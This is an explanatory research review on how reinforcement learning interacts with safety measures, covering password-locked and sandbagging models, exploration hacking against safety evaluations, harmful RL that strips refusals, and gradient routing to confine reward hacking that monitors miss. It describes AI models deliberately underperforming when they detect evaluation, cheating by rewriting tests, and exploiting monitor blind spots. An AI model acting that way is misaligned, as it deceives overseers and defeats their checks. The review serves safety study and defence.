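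Researchers are now trying to predict which traits RL will favour. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it starts out rare. For example, if a hundred environments each reward a different trick, training reinforces each trick in only one of them, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards in all hundred. The same would apply to a villain's competence, because a general habit of solving problems properly could earn a reward in every environment where the villain appears. That makes the habit easier to restore than a hundred separate skills. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.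 A developer could use such measurements to find out whether a planned run would tend to weaken a coupling before starting it.

Defenders of the persona approach reply that a model's personas influence which answers it samples at the start of RL. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes between exploring actions and exploring motives. Successful actions earn more reward than failed ones, but the reward is usually the same whether the model acted out of helpfulness or deceit. The developer may therefore be able to influence the motives without reducing the reward, so RL is less likely to undo the change.

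Geodesic's model of motives includes an aligned way of thinking and a misaligned one that succeed equally often during training but behave differently afterwards. Because they earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common comes to dominate, and a developer watching the training would see no difference between them. Coupling could make their success rates differ. If the misaligned way of thinking succeeded only 10% of the time, RL would select against it from the first step, even if it had started out more common, provided that the model sampled the aligned one often enough to learn from it.

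This works only if the developer attaches the incompetence to the misaligned motive itself, not just to a villainous manner of speaking. The owl experiments are limited evidence that a developer can do this, because they attached a preference to a state that came from training on harmful advice. No one has shown that a model that behaves well to earn a reward is in a similar state.

It is also unclear how long personas keep shaping what RL explores. The post on motives acknowledges that a model's character can drift during heavy RL, and that as companies spend as much computation on RL as on pretraining, models may develop forms of agency that have little to do with any character. One possibility, from Marks and colleagues, is a "router", a small component that learns to choose whichever persona is most useful for the task. If RL produced such a router in a model with a weakened villain,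 the Assistant would score better than the villain on nearly everything, so the router would learn to choose the Assistant for harmful tasks as well.

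## What has happened when weakened or defended models were trained with reinforcement learning?

No published experiment seems to have made a misaligned persona incompetent and then trained the model with RL. In the closest experiments, a cue in the prompt, such as a password, takes the place of the persona and determines whether the model does well or badly. The researchers then reward good answers in the condition where the model does badly.

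### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, asked when fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. Natural examples are rare, so they made their own by fine-tuning models on two kinds of example:

$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

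When the password surrounds the problem $x$, the model learns to give the best answer $y$ it can. Without the password, it learns to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU questions.

If the password stands for the Assistant, its absence stands for the villain. As with coupling, the lock can only suppress the ability.

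Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject outside the lock's training data weren't very effective, because the lock had spread to that subject too. That spread is mildly encouraging for the persona proposal, which works only if the villain is also incompetent at tasks nobody thought to include in its training.

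For RL, the researchers had no demonstrations and could only tell right answers from wrong ones. One of their methods, expert iteration, ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the model answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random. If the locked model solves 10% of the problems, all 64 answers can be correct. If it solves 1%, about six are correct and the other 58 are wrong. If it solves none, it is fine-tuned only on wrong answers.

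Expert iteration and a repeated form of direct preference optimisation recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and code criticism. They did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which could solve very little. RL also failed when the locked model produced tokens at random from a fixed distribution. Starting with mediocre demonstrations often got the model to high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone.

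This resembles the hardest test of whether the weakening survives, in which someone with access to the weights forces the model to answer as the villain and rewards it for succeeding. It doesn't show what ordinary RL would do, because the researchers didn't train the model with the password present and then measure its ability without it.

The experiments are also old for this field. The models were small and did not use the long written reasoning of current ones, and the researchers couldn't get PPO, then a standard RL algorithm, to work well. They had trained the weak models to imitate strong answers, so even the failures were real attempts that RL could build on. A villain persona that ignores the question would give RL less to build on.

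One small experiment is relevant to creating the weakness in pretraining. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but every model eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations.

### A lock that resisted reinforcement learning

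*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own, such as a goal that emerged in training or the model's reasoning about the situation. Later work on models that reason about their own underperformance supports this warning.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, studied models that avoid good answers during RL so that training has nothing useful to reinforce. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write subtly faulty programs whenever the task included a line of code associated with safety testing. The model passed about 20% of test cases when that line was present and about 65% when it was absent, the same as before fine-tuning.

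They then used RL to reward correct programs. A model with 40 steps of lock training recovered to two to three times its initial score. A model with 180 steps had flat scores during RL, and its gains on new problems were about as small as those of the competent mode. Both models remained competent when the cue was absent.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the persona proposal, and the result is surprisingly favorable. Whether RL can build on a 20% success rate depends on how the successes are spread across problems, because a group of answers to the same problem carries a signal only if it contains both successes and failures. If every answer had an independent 20% chance of passing, 97% of groups of 16 would contain both. But a model that always solves one problem in five and always fails the rest also averages 20%, and none of its groups would carry a signal.

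A simpler experiment on multiple-choice biology questions suggests that this kind of consistency matters. Jang and colleagues trained one model to choose any wrong answer, and RL raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. They trained another to always choose the shortest answer, and RL did not improve its accuracy. A model with a fixed rule tends to give the same answer every time it sees a question, so all the answers in a group earn the same reward, and RL needs rewards that differ. The locked programming model varied its wording more than the original did, but varied wording alone doesn't make the rewards differ.

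In another experiment, the model had a search tool for biology questions and was trained to do badly when the prompt carried an evaluation tag. RL rewarded accuracy with and without the tag. The model learned to search more often in both conditions, but it became more accurate only without the tag and less accurate with it. The search habit therefore spread from the competent mode to the incompetent one, but the gain in accuracy did not. This is some evidence that improving the Assistant need not improve a weakened persona, at least over a short run.

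How the researchers created the deficit also affected how long it lasted under RL. On a task of writing efficient code for graphics processors, a model that was merely told to do badly recovered within 100 steps of RL, while one trained with RL to do badly stayed well below its original level for more than 500 steps.

Supervised fine-tuning removed the deficit far more effectively than RL did. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the programming models on good solutions from a smaller model, the weakly locked model recovered fully in about 80 steps and the strongly locked one in about 100, so the stronger lock delayed recovery by only about 20 steps. An attacker would surely use demonstrations if RL stalled, and a company's next round of supervised fine-tuning might undo the lock by accident.

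The locked models also differ from a stupid villain in that they add their faults on purpose, after reasoning in writing that they are probably facing a safety evaluation and should underperform. A villain trained this way would be pretending to be incompetent, and it might stop when it mattered. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the weights of the locked programming model's adapter, its accuracy with the cue briefly rose, because the noise damaged the lock before it destroyed the underlying skill.

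Other elicitation studies from 2026 found that locked abilities were still accessible without further training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) covers locks that researchers installed through prompting, supervised fine-tuning, RL and circuit breaking. According to the paper, early layers use one direction in the model's internal activity to signal whether it should underperform, and a later layer uses that signal to produce an answer. The researchers could bring out the locked ability by changing the activity as the model ran.

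*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar technique that needs about 40 pairs of recordings from the model's honest and underperforming modes. The technique was less reliable when the researchers added circuit breaking to the lock. A persona's deficit could withstand RL but still fail against someone who can edit the network's activity.

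Older research on "sleeper agents" may be the better comparison for ordinary RL that never brings out the villain. Those models misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Jang and colleagues report that RL without the trigger largely failed to remove the behaviour. A villain's incompetence might also last. But the sleeper agents' behaviour didn't depend on lacking a skill that RL was improving at the same time.

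### Harmful reinforcement learning against defended models

The defences from earlier sections, including SEAM and CTRAP, were designed to resist supervised attacks. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested them against harmful RL, in which an automatic grader rewards harmful answers. The attacker needs harmful requests but not answers to them.

On undefended models, RL was a more dangerous attack than supervised fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning at a common learning rate raised the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 5.8% to 65.5%, but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 89.4% to 33.2%. RL raised the share of harmful answers to 78.6% and left mathematics accuracy almost unchanged at 89.2%. A defence therefore can't rely on harmful training making the model less capable if the attacker uses RL.

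These are the results for the same model with each defence. The column on hazardous knowledge shows accuracy on WMDP questions that Feng and colleagues had reworded to make their harmful purpose explicit:

| Defence | School mathematics before RL | Harmful answers before RL | Harmful answers after RL | Hazardous knowledge after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 5.8% | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| Representation noising | 77.0% | 1.9% | 75.4% | 62.3% |
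| CTRAP | 60.2% | 0.0% | 68.7% | 53.4% |
| Booster | 69.0% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 38.5% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 6.1% | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| TokenBuncher | 87.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 8.0% |

Across the three models and four RL algorithms in the study, the older defences stopped working within 50 steps. After the attack, the SEAM and CTRAP models could still answer more than half of the hazardous questions, so they had not collapsed as their designers intended.

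Feng and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards fixed answers along a fairly predictable path that a defender can simulate, while RL takes a more variable path. Self-destruction probably also fails because a collapsed model's gibberish earns little reward for harmfulness, so RL trains the model away from collapse.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods because Feng and colleagues used default settings for all of them. SEAM's settings seem to have suited this model badly, since SEAM damaged its mathematical ability before any attack. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a defence to withstand RL just because it withstood supervised training.

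TokenBuncher, their own defence, removes the variety that RL depends on. The relevant measure is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected reward $J$ has a limit set by the average entropy $\bar H$ of the model's answers:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

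Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $C$ is a constant. A model with only two possible answers, refusal and compliance, shows why. If compliance has probability $\varepsilon$ and earns a reward of 1, while refusal earns 0, the gradient is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this is 0.25, and at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ it is about 0.0001, which is about 2,500 times smaller.

The bound offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. A lone harmful answer in a group of four gets an advantage of about +1.73, however unlikely it was. The rarity of such answers is what protects the model. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a run that samples 10,000 answers would contain about one harmful answer.

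The simplest version of the defence trains the model directly to lower its entropy on harmful requests. This wasn't enough, because the model still gave varied answers to some requests outside the training data. After harmful RL, 42.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on StrongREJECT were harmful. Feng and colleagues therefore used RL for the defence as well. The model samples answers to harmful requests and gets more reward when their entropy is lower. On ordinary requests, it gets more reward for staying close to the original model.

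Low entropy alone leaves another weakness. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, "Sure" has 0.09%, and all other words share the remaining 0.01%. If an attack pushes the refusal down, "Sure" inherits about 90% of the probability it loses. TokenBuncher scrambles these leftovers with an additional loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p(y^\star) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{y \ne y^\star} \tilde z_y \log p(y)$$

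The preferred token is $y^\star$, and $\tilde z_y$ are random shares that add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, training spreads 1% of the probability randomly over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that raises the probability of unlikely tokens then mostly amplifies noise, and the model writes gibberish. This is another form of self-destruction, but one designed around the way RL changes a model.

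In the main tests, no more than 2% of the answers from a model defended with TokenBuncher were harmful after the attack, whichever RL algorithm the attacker used. Running the attack for 500 steps made almost no difference. The share of harmful answers reached about 14% on requests unlike those used to train the defence. Feng and colleagues recommend combining TokenBuncher with a defence such as SEAM against attackers who start with supervised fine-tuning and then switch to RL, and report that the combination ruins the attacked model.

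They also tested a sequence that most earlier work on self-destruction had left out, training a defended model on school mathematics with ordinary RL before attacking it with harmful RL. After the attack, at most 0.25% of its answers were harmful on either of two benchmarks. Supervised training on number puzzles before the attack didn't disable the defence either. This is evidence that the defence passes the mildest test of survival, but school mathematics is very different from the harmful requests, and training on a closer subject might do more damage.

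TokenBuncher protects refusal, which is much easier to make predictable than incompetence because a model can refuse thousands of requests in nearly the same words. A villain has to fail at programming, planning and persuasion in a way that suits each task. Still, TokenBuncher's success is consistent with the experiment on shortest answers. A villain that always makes the same mistake would be harder to improve with RL than one that makes many different mistakes, because varied attempts are more likely to include an accidental success.

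### What reinforcement learning added to gpt-oss

OpenAI tried harmful RL on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on difficult science questions held up. This shows fairly cleanly that RL can remove refusals without much loss of ability, and it agrees with Feng and colleagues' results on smaller models.

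The other experiments provide less evidence about whether RL restores weakened abilities. To improve gpt-oss at biology, Wallace and colleagues combined RL with specialist data and a web browser. Scores rose substantially on several tests, but they attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to browsing. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model without the same reduction, so there was no obvious deficit for RL to repair.

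RL on 264 hacking challenges raised the score on professional-level cybersecurity problems by less than the margin of error. The original model never refused these tasks and had already gone through extensive RL. Because nobody had hidden its skill, it serves as a rough control for the locked models. If a locked model's score jumps after a short RL run, the model is therefore more likely to have recovered an old ability than learned a new one, though the tasks and models differ between the two cases.

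### Traits that last through training

Developers have had some success at making good behaviour last. Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different mixtures of text about AI, then gave them all the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on extra stories of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action in 9% of test questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

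In the same study, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs also behaved better after post-training than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may have made it easier for post-training to target. Adding stories of incompetent villains to pretraining might therefore make a model behave better after post-training, whether or not the villain persona stays incompetent.

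The post-training in that study was supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, with no RL on the model's own answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extended the test to the training that produces reasoning models. Midtraining means continuing pretraining on chosen documents before post-training starts. Some readers of OpenAI's results emphasise that the effects tended to fade, while others emphasise that differences remained in multiple-choice and chat tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported more success with documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour, and some of the benefits lasted through later RL.

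In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how such traits fail. They midtrained models on documents about AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages according to a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to follow the charter or minimise cost. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew lowered this to 13%.

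RL weakened the trait even without conflicting examples. In a model that answered without written reasoning, midtraining gave a 34% uplift in charter-following over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8% after RL on the same ambiguous task. With written reasoning, the uplift started out moderate and shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

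These results come from an artificial task, mostly with one run per condition, but they suggest one way a weakened persona could fail. The model might keep describing the villain as a fool while the villain solves the problem. A developer who only asked the model about its characters would miss this failure. The 164 conflicting examples resemble a small flaw in a company's training data, though Baines and colleagues tested their effect only with supervised fine-tuning.

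The most encouraging evidence comes from training beneficial traits directly with RL. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's RL data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests, so the reward mattered more than the content of the conversations.

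They then tried to bring out harmful personas with prompts. Across five health and mental-health tests, a prompt describing a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt describing a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the training made the model harder to prompt into harmful behaviour without making it unresponsive to prompts in general.

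Harmful fine-tuning gave a similar result. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and measured the change in five scores. The table shows how far three of them fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model before RL | Model with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |

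The trait-trained model still learned to give bad health advice, but its other behaviour changed much less. The comparison model hadn't been through RL, so the protection could come from large amounts of RL in general rather than from the beneficial traits. The harmful training also consisted of fine-tuning on bad answers, with no sign of RL, so the result doesn't show whether the traits would survive RL that rewards misbehaviour.

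None of this made the harmful persona less capable. The model with trait training solved 30.5% of a set of realistic software problems, compared with 23.4% for the model with ordinary RL, and a harmful persona that shares its weights could benefit from the same improvement. Even if the persona appears a tenth as often, it can do just as much damage when it does appear.

The rewards also differ. Ordinary RL can reinforce a good disposition, or at least leave it alone, because a company has many reasons to reward honesty and care. But it would do nothing to preserve a harmful persona's incompetence, because hardly any task rewards failure.

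Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training bring out a persona only superficially, while RL may entrench it. They warn that RL could entrench harmful personas too. If a flawed grader rewarded a villain persona for cheating skilfully, RL might restore the persona's competence and make it harder to remove.

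## Can gradient routing confine harmful abilities to weights that are then deleted?

If RL can entrench a harmful persona, a developer has reason to control which weights change when the model learns something harmful. Gradient routing does this by confining harmful learning to a part of the network that can be deleted later.

### An example with two blocks

Suppose a network has a main block and a side block, and its skill at some harmful task is the sum of a number $c$ in the main block and a number $s$ in the side block. Both start at 0, and full skill is 1. The loss on every harmful example is

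$$L = \tfrac12\,(1 - c - s)^2$$

The loss depends only on the sum, so ordinary training raises $c$ and $s$ equally until each is 0.5. Deleting the side block then removes only half the skill.

Now suppose a classifier flags half of the harmful examples. Flagged examples update only $s$, while the ones it misses update both numbers. For every step that $c$ takes, $s$ takes two, so training ends with $c$ at 1/3 and $s$ at 2/3. If the classifier flags a share $f$ of the harmful examples, the main block ends up with

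$$c = \frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

which is about 0.09 when $f$ is 90%.

A developer could instead discard the flagged examples and train an ordinary model on the rest. But that model can still learn from the examples the classifier missed, and with enough of them it reaches full skill, all of it in weights that the developer keeps. Routing leaks less because training on the flagged examples has already reduced the error, so the model learns less from the missed ones. If the developer trained on all the flagged examples first, $s$ would reach 1, and the missed examples would then change nothing.

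Unlabelled harmful examples tend to be learned in the side block, which already handles such data. Researchers call this absorption. It can only happen if the side block is switched on when the model processes an unlabelled harmful example, since otherwise the block can't reduce the error. Developers usually also train on some harmless examples with the side block switched off, so that the main block learns to work alone.

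### Forests and viruses

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* and proposed absorption to explain their results. In one experiment, they routed training updates from the word "California" to a single number in the network's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never routed updates from those words there.

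For their main test, they trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to make it bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the training updates from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A little more training on the other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

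When some forest stories lacked labels, this method beat filtering, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method. The routed model was also worse at ordinary stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for that, the routed model under full labelling resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity.

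Results from DEMix, a competing method, support the absorption account. DEMix sends each example through either a harmful or a harmless block, never both, so the harmful block can't reduce the error on an unlabeled story. When labels were incomplete, deleting the harmful block didn't make the model any worse at forest stories.

In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology terms, including "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than on virology text. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and retrained it on two virology examples. Afterwards, the probability it typically gave to the correct next token was still 17% lower on virology text than before the deletion, and 3% lower on web text.

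A forum reader objected that the virology retraining had used far less varied data than the repair. When the researchers retrained the model on its original mixture instead, the virology figure was still about 10% lower, while web text recovered almost completely. This is evidence of real removal, but the effect is modest. One of the researchers also reported that the team could not get the same procedure to work for unlearning in a model that was already trained, so the routing probably has to be in place while the model is learning the ability.

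### A closer match to filtering

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter with a method called selective gradient masking. They divide the training data into three parts:

- Examples that are confidently harmful update only the forget weights, the ones the developer will delete.
- Examples that are confidently harmless pass through the network with the forget weights set to zero, so they update only the rest.
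- Everything else trains the whole network in the usual way.

They tested how well the method tolerates labelling errors by pretraining a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted ability. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage rate of 0.7%. The rate stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

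The team also checked which weights the unlabelled text would change. Spanish text mostly updated the forget weights, as absorption predicts. But the remaining weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of an update doesn't fully show what the model learns from it.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology and compared routing with two filters. A weak filter left out biology articles, and a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered model. The last two columns compare each model, before that fine-tuning, with an ordinary one, and show how much less training the ordinary model would have needed to do as well:

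| Treatment | Steps to relearn biology | Training lost on related sciences | Training lost on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 325 | 7% | none (10% gained) |
| Strict filter | 350 | 67% | none (15% gained) |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 38% | 5% |

A model that had unlearned biology with RMU caught up in 50 steps. Routing was about as durable as filtering on this test, and it preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter did.

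A model that is worse overall might relearn biology slowly for that reason alone, so the researchers repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. The routed model still took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. However, it improved at biology faster at first, which suggests that part of the knowledge was only hidden.

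A less obvious weakness is that the routed model was already poor at biology before the deletion, performing like an ordinary model given 85% less training. Much of the biology therefore never entered the network, and the deletion had less to remove than the final scores suggest. With looser masking and more forget weights, the model performed as if it had received 30% less training before the deletion and 88% less afterwards, compared with 95% less for weak filtering. This version is better evidence that routing can hold a useful ability in one place.

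In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, giving a model one removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They wanted to let a developer switch on virology for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. On models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. This held after brief fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the missing subject, a much weaker attack than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used.

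With labels on only half of the training data, routing did clearly better than filtering. On subjects that were meant to be missing, the filtered model matched an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the routed model matched one that had completed 60%. Absorption could explain the difference, but Roland and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly. They also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They acknowledge that a clean split may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, as a villain's programming skill does.

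### Routing while RL runs

All of those language models learned from fixed text. Cloud and colleagues included a small RL experiment, in which an agent on a five-by-five grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The developer wanted it to choose diamonds but could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when the developer could see. Ordinary RL with a penalty for visible ghosts taught the agent to avoid ghosts when supervised and to walk to nearby ones otherwise. The researchers instead routed the supervised diamond and ghost episodes to separate blocks and used only the diamond block. With 5% of the squares supervised, this method did about as well as the others did with 30%.

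*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with a method called GRAFT. The paper starts from a reward with loopholes and a monitor that detects some ways of exploiting them but always misses others. The usual response is to penalise whatever the monitor flags. The model can then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because those still earn the full reward.

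GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size, each consisting of extra neurons in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the cheating. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample answers with both adapters on, and score them with the unmodified reward.
2. Run the monitor on every answer.
3. Let unflagged answers update both adapters. Let flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
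4. Switch the forget adapter off, sample answers in a separate "anchor" environment that has no loopholes, and use them to update the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. If $\ell$ is the GRPO loss on each group of answers, the gradients for the retain adapter $R$ and the forget adapter $F$ are proportional to

$$g_R = \nabla_R\big[\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + 0\cdot\ell_{\text{flagged}} + \ell_{\text{anchor}}\big], \qquad g_F = \nabla_F\big[\ell_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\,\ell_{\text{flagged}}\big]$$

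The two-block example shows why the flagged update is doubled. A missed example raises both $c$ and $s$, so their sum rises by two steps, whereas without doubling a flagged example would raise it by only one. RL would then reinforce flagged cheating half as strongly as unflagged cheating, and the monitor would become a mild penalty that the model could learn to avoid. Doubling the flagged update removes this difference and also reduces the main block's share of the skill in the example from a third to a quarter.

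GRAFT also changes how GRPO compares answers. Suppose a group contains two flagged cheats that earn 1, an honest answer that earns 1, and an honest answer that fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, which gives the honest answers advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The retain adapter learns only from those two, so its updates would on balance make honest answers less likely. GRAFT leaves the flagged answers out of the average, which lowers it to 0.5. The honest answers then get +1.15 and −1.15, which sum to zero, as in an ordinary group.

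### What happened to the cheating

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model receives a few integers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It must also return the code that tests its answer, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule about using each integer once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected every always-passing test and nothing else. After preparatory fine-tuning but before RL, the model cheated 4.7% of the time.

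Without a safeguard, RL taught the model to use always-passing tests in most of its answers. A penalty on flagged answers stopped that, but the model then deleted the rule about the numbers in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 1.6%, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before RL.

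The control without routing had the same two adapters, but every answer updated both. It learned the task equally well and still cheated about 22% of the time after the researchers deleted one adapter, so the benefit came from the routing and not just from deleting an adapter. But the result depends partly on the tasks, since inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating.

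The forget adapter had also learned something broader than one trick. Ward and colleagues gave the trained models two other sets of programming problems, with similar instructions and tests that the model could edit:

| Model | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| After RL, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| After RL, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

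On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated by copying the expected answers into its program, which was impossible in the number puzzle. This is encouraging for routing a persona, which also has to carry over to new situations. But the rates varied widely between runs. In four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the cheating hardly spread, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by three to seven points, evidently because some useful skill had ended up in that adapter.

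Ward and colleagues also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B. They trained it on records of other models doing long programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks and told it to look for ways to pass without doing the work. It never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated about 30% of the time, and a model trained without routing cheated about 80% of the time. On ordinary prompts the benefit was unclear, because most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks and the version without routing solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

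The original model cheated 30% of the time when told to, so if the deletion only removed what the model had since learned, we would expect a cheating rate near 30% rather than zero. The honest records may have trained the retain adapter to counteract the forget adapter, and this effect may have remained after the forget adapter was deleted. The model would then have a learned tendency to avoid cheating, which later training could weaken like any other. Ward and colleagues point out that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction.

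### Three explanations and some failures

The monitor never flagged some kinds of cheating, and those answers updated the retain adapter as well. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it learned so little from them:

- The model may seldom have tried them. If it already earns the full reward with an always-passing test, it gains nothing by discovering a subtler cheat.
- Once the forget adapter makes all cheating likely, an unflagged cheat is no surprise to the model, so it produces a smaller update. Inoculation prompting may work in a similar way.
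- Absorption may direct more of each update to the forget adapter, because it already has features related to cheating.

In the number puzzle, the undetected cheats never became common, which fits the first explanation. But that explanation can't account for the supervised experiment, where the researchers chose the examples. A fixed inoculation doesn't fully explain that experiment either, because a forget adapter trained in advance and then frozen did worse than GRAFT. The evidence for absorption in RL is weak. In informal tests on small models, the size of the updates didn't separate the two adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

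Ward and colleagues found that ordinary low-rank adapters separated cheating from honest behaviour less well. They suspect this is because two such adapters add their changes to the same matrix, so unflagged examples change them in similar ways. The problem is most extreme in the two-block example, where every missed example changes $c$ and $s$ by the same amount.

The method had mixed results on six toy tasks with a 135-million-weight model. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and earns extra reward for padding its answer with "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor catches every one of these words except "indeed". With a reward penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time, but GRAFT prevented this. When the researchers gave the monitor for an addition task the same blind spot, however, the model trained with GRAFT cheated about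 60% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from a monitor's blind spot alone whether routing will prevent the cheating that the monitor misses.

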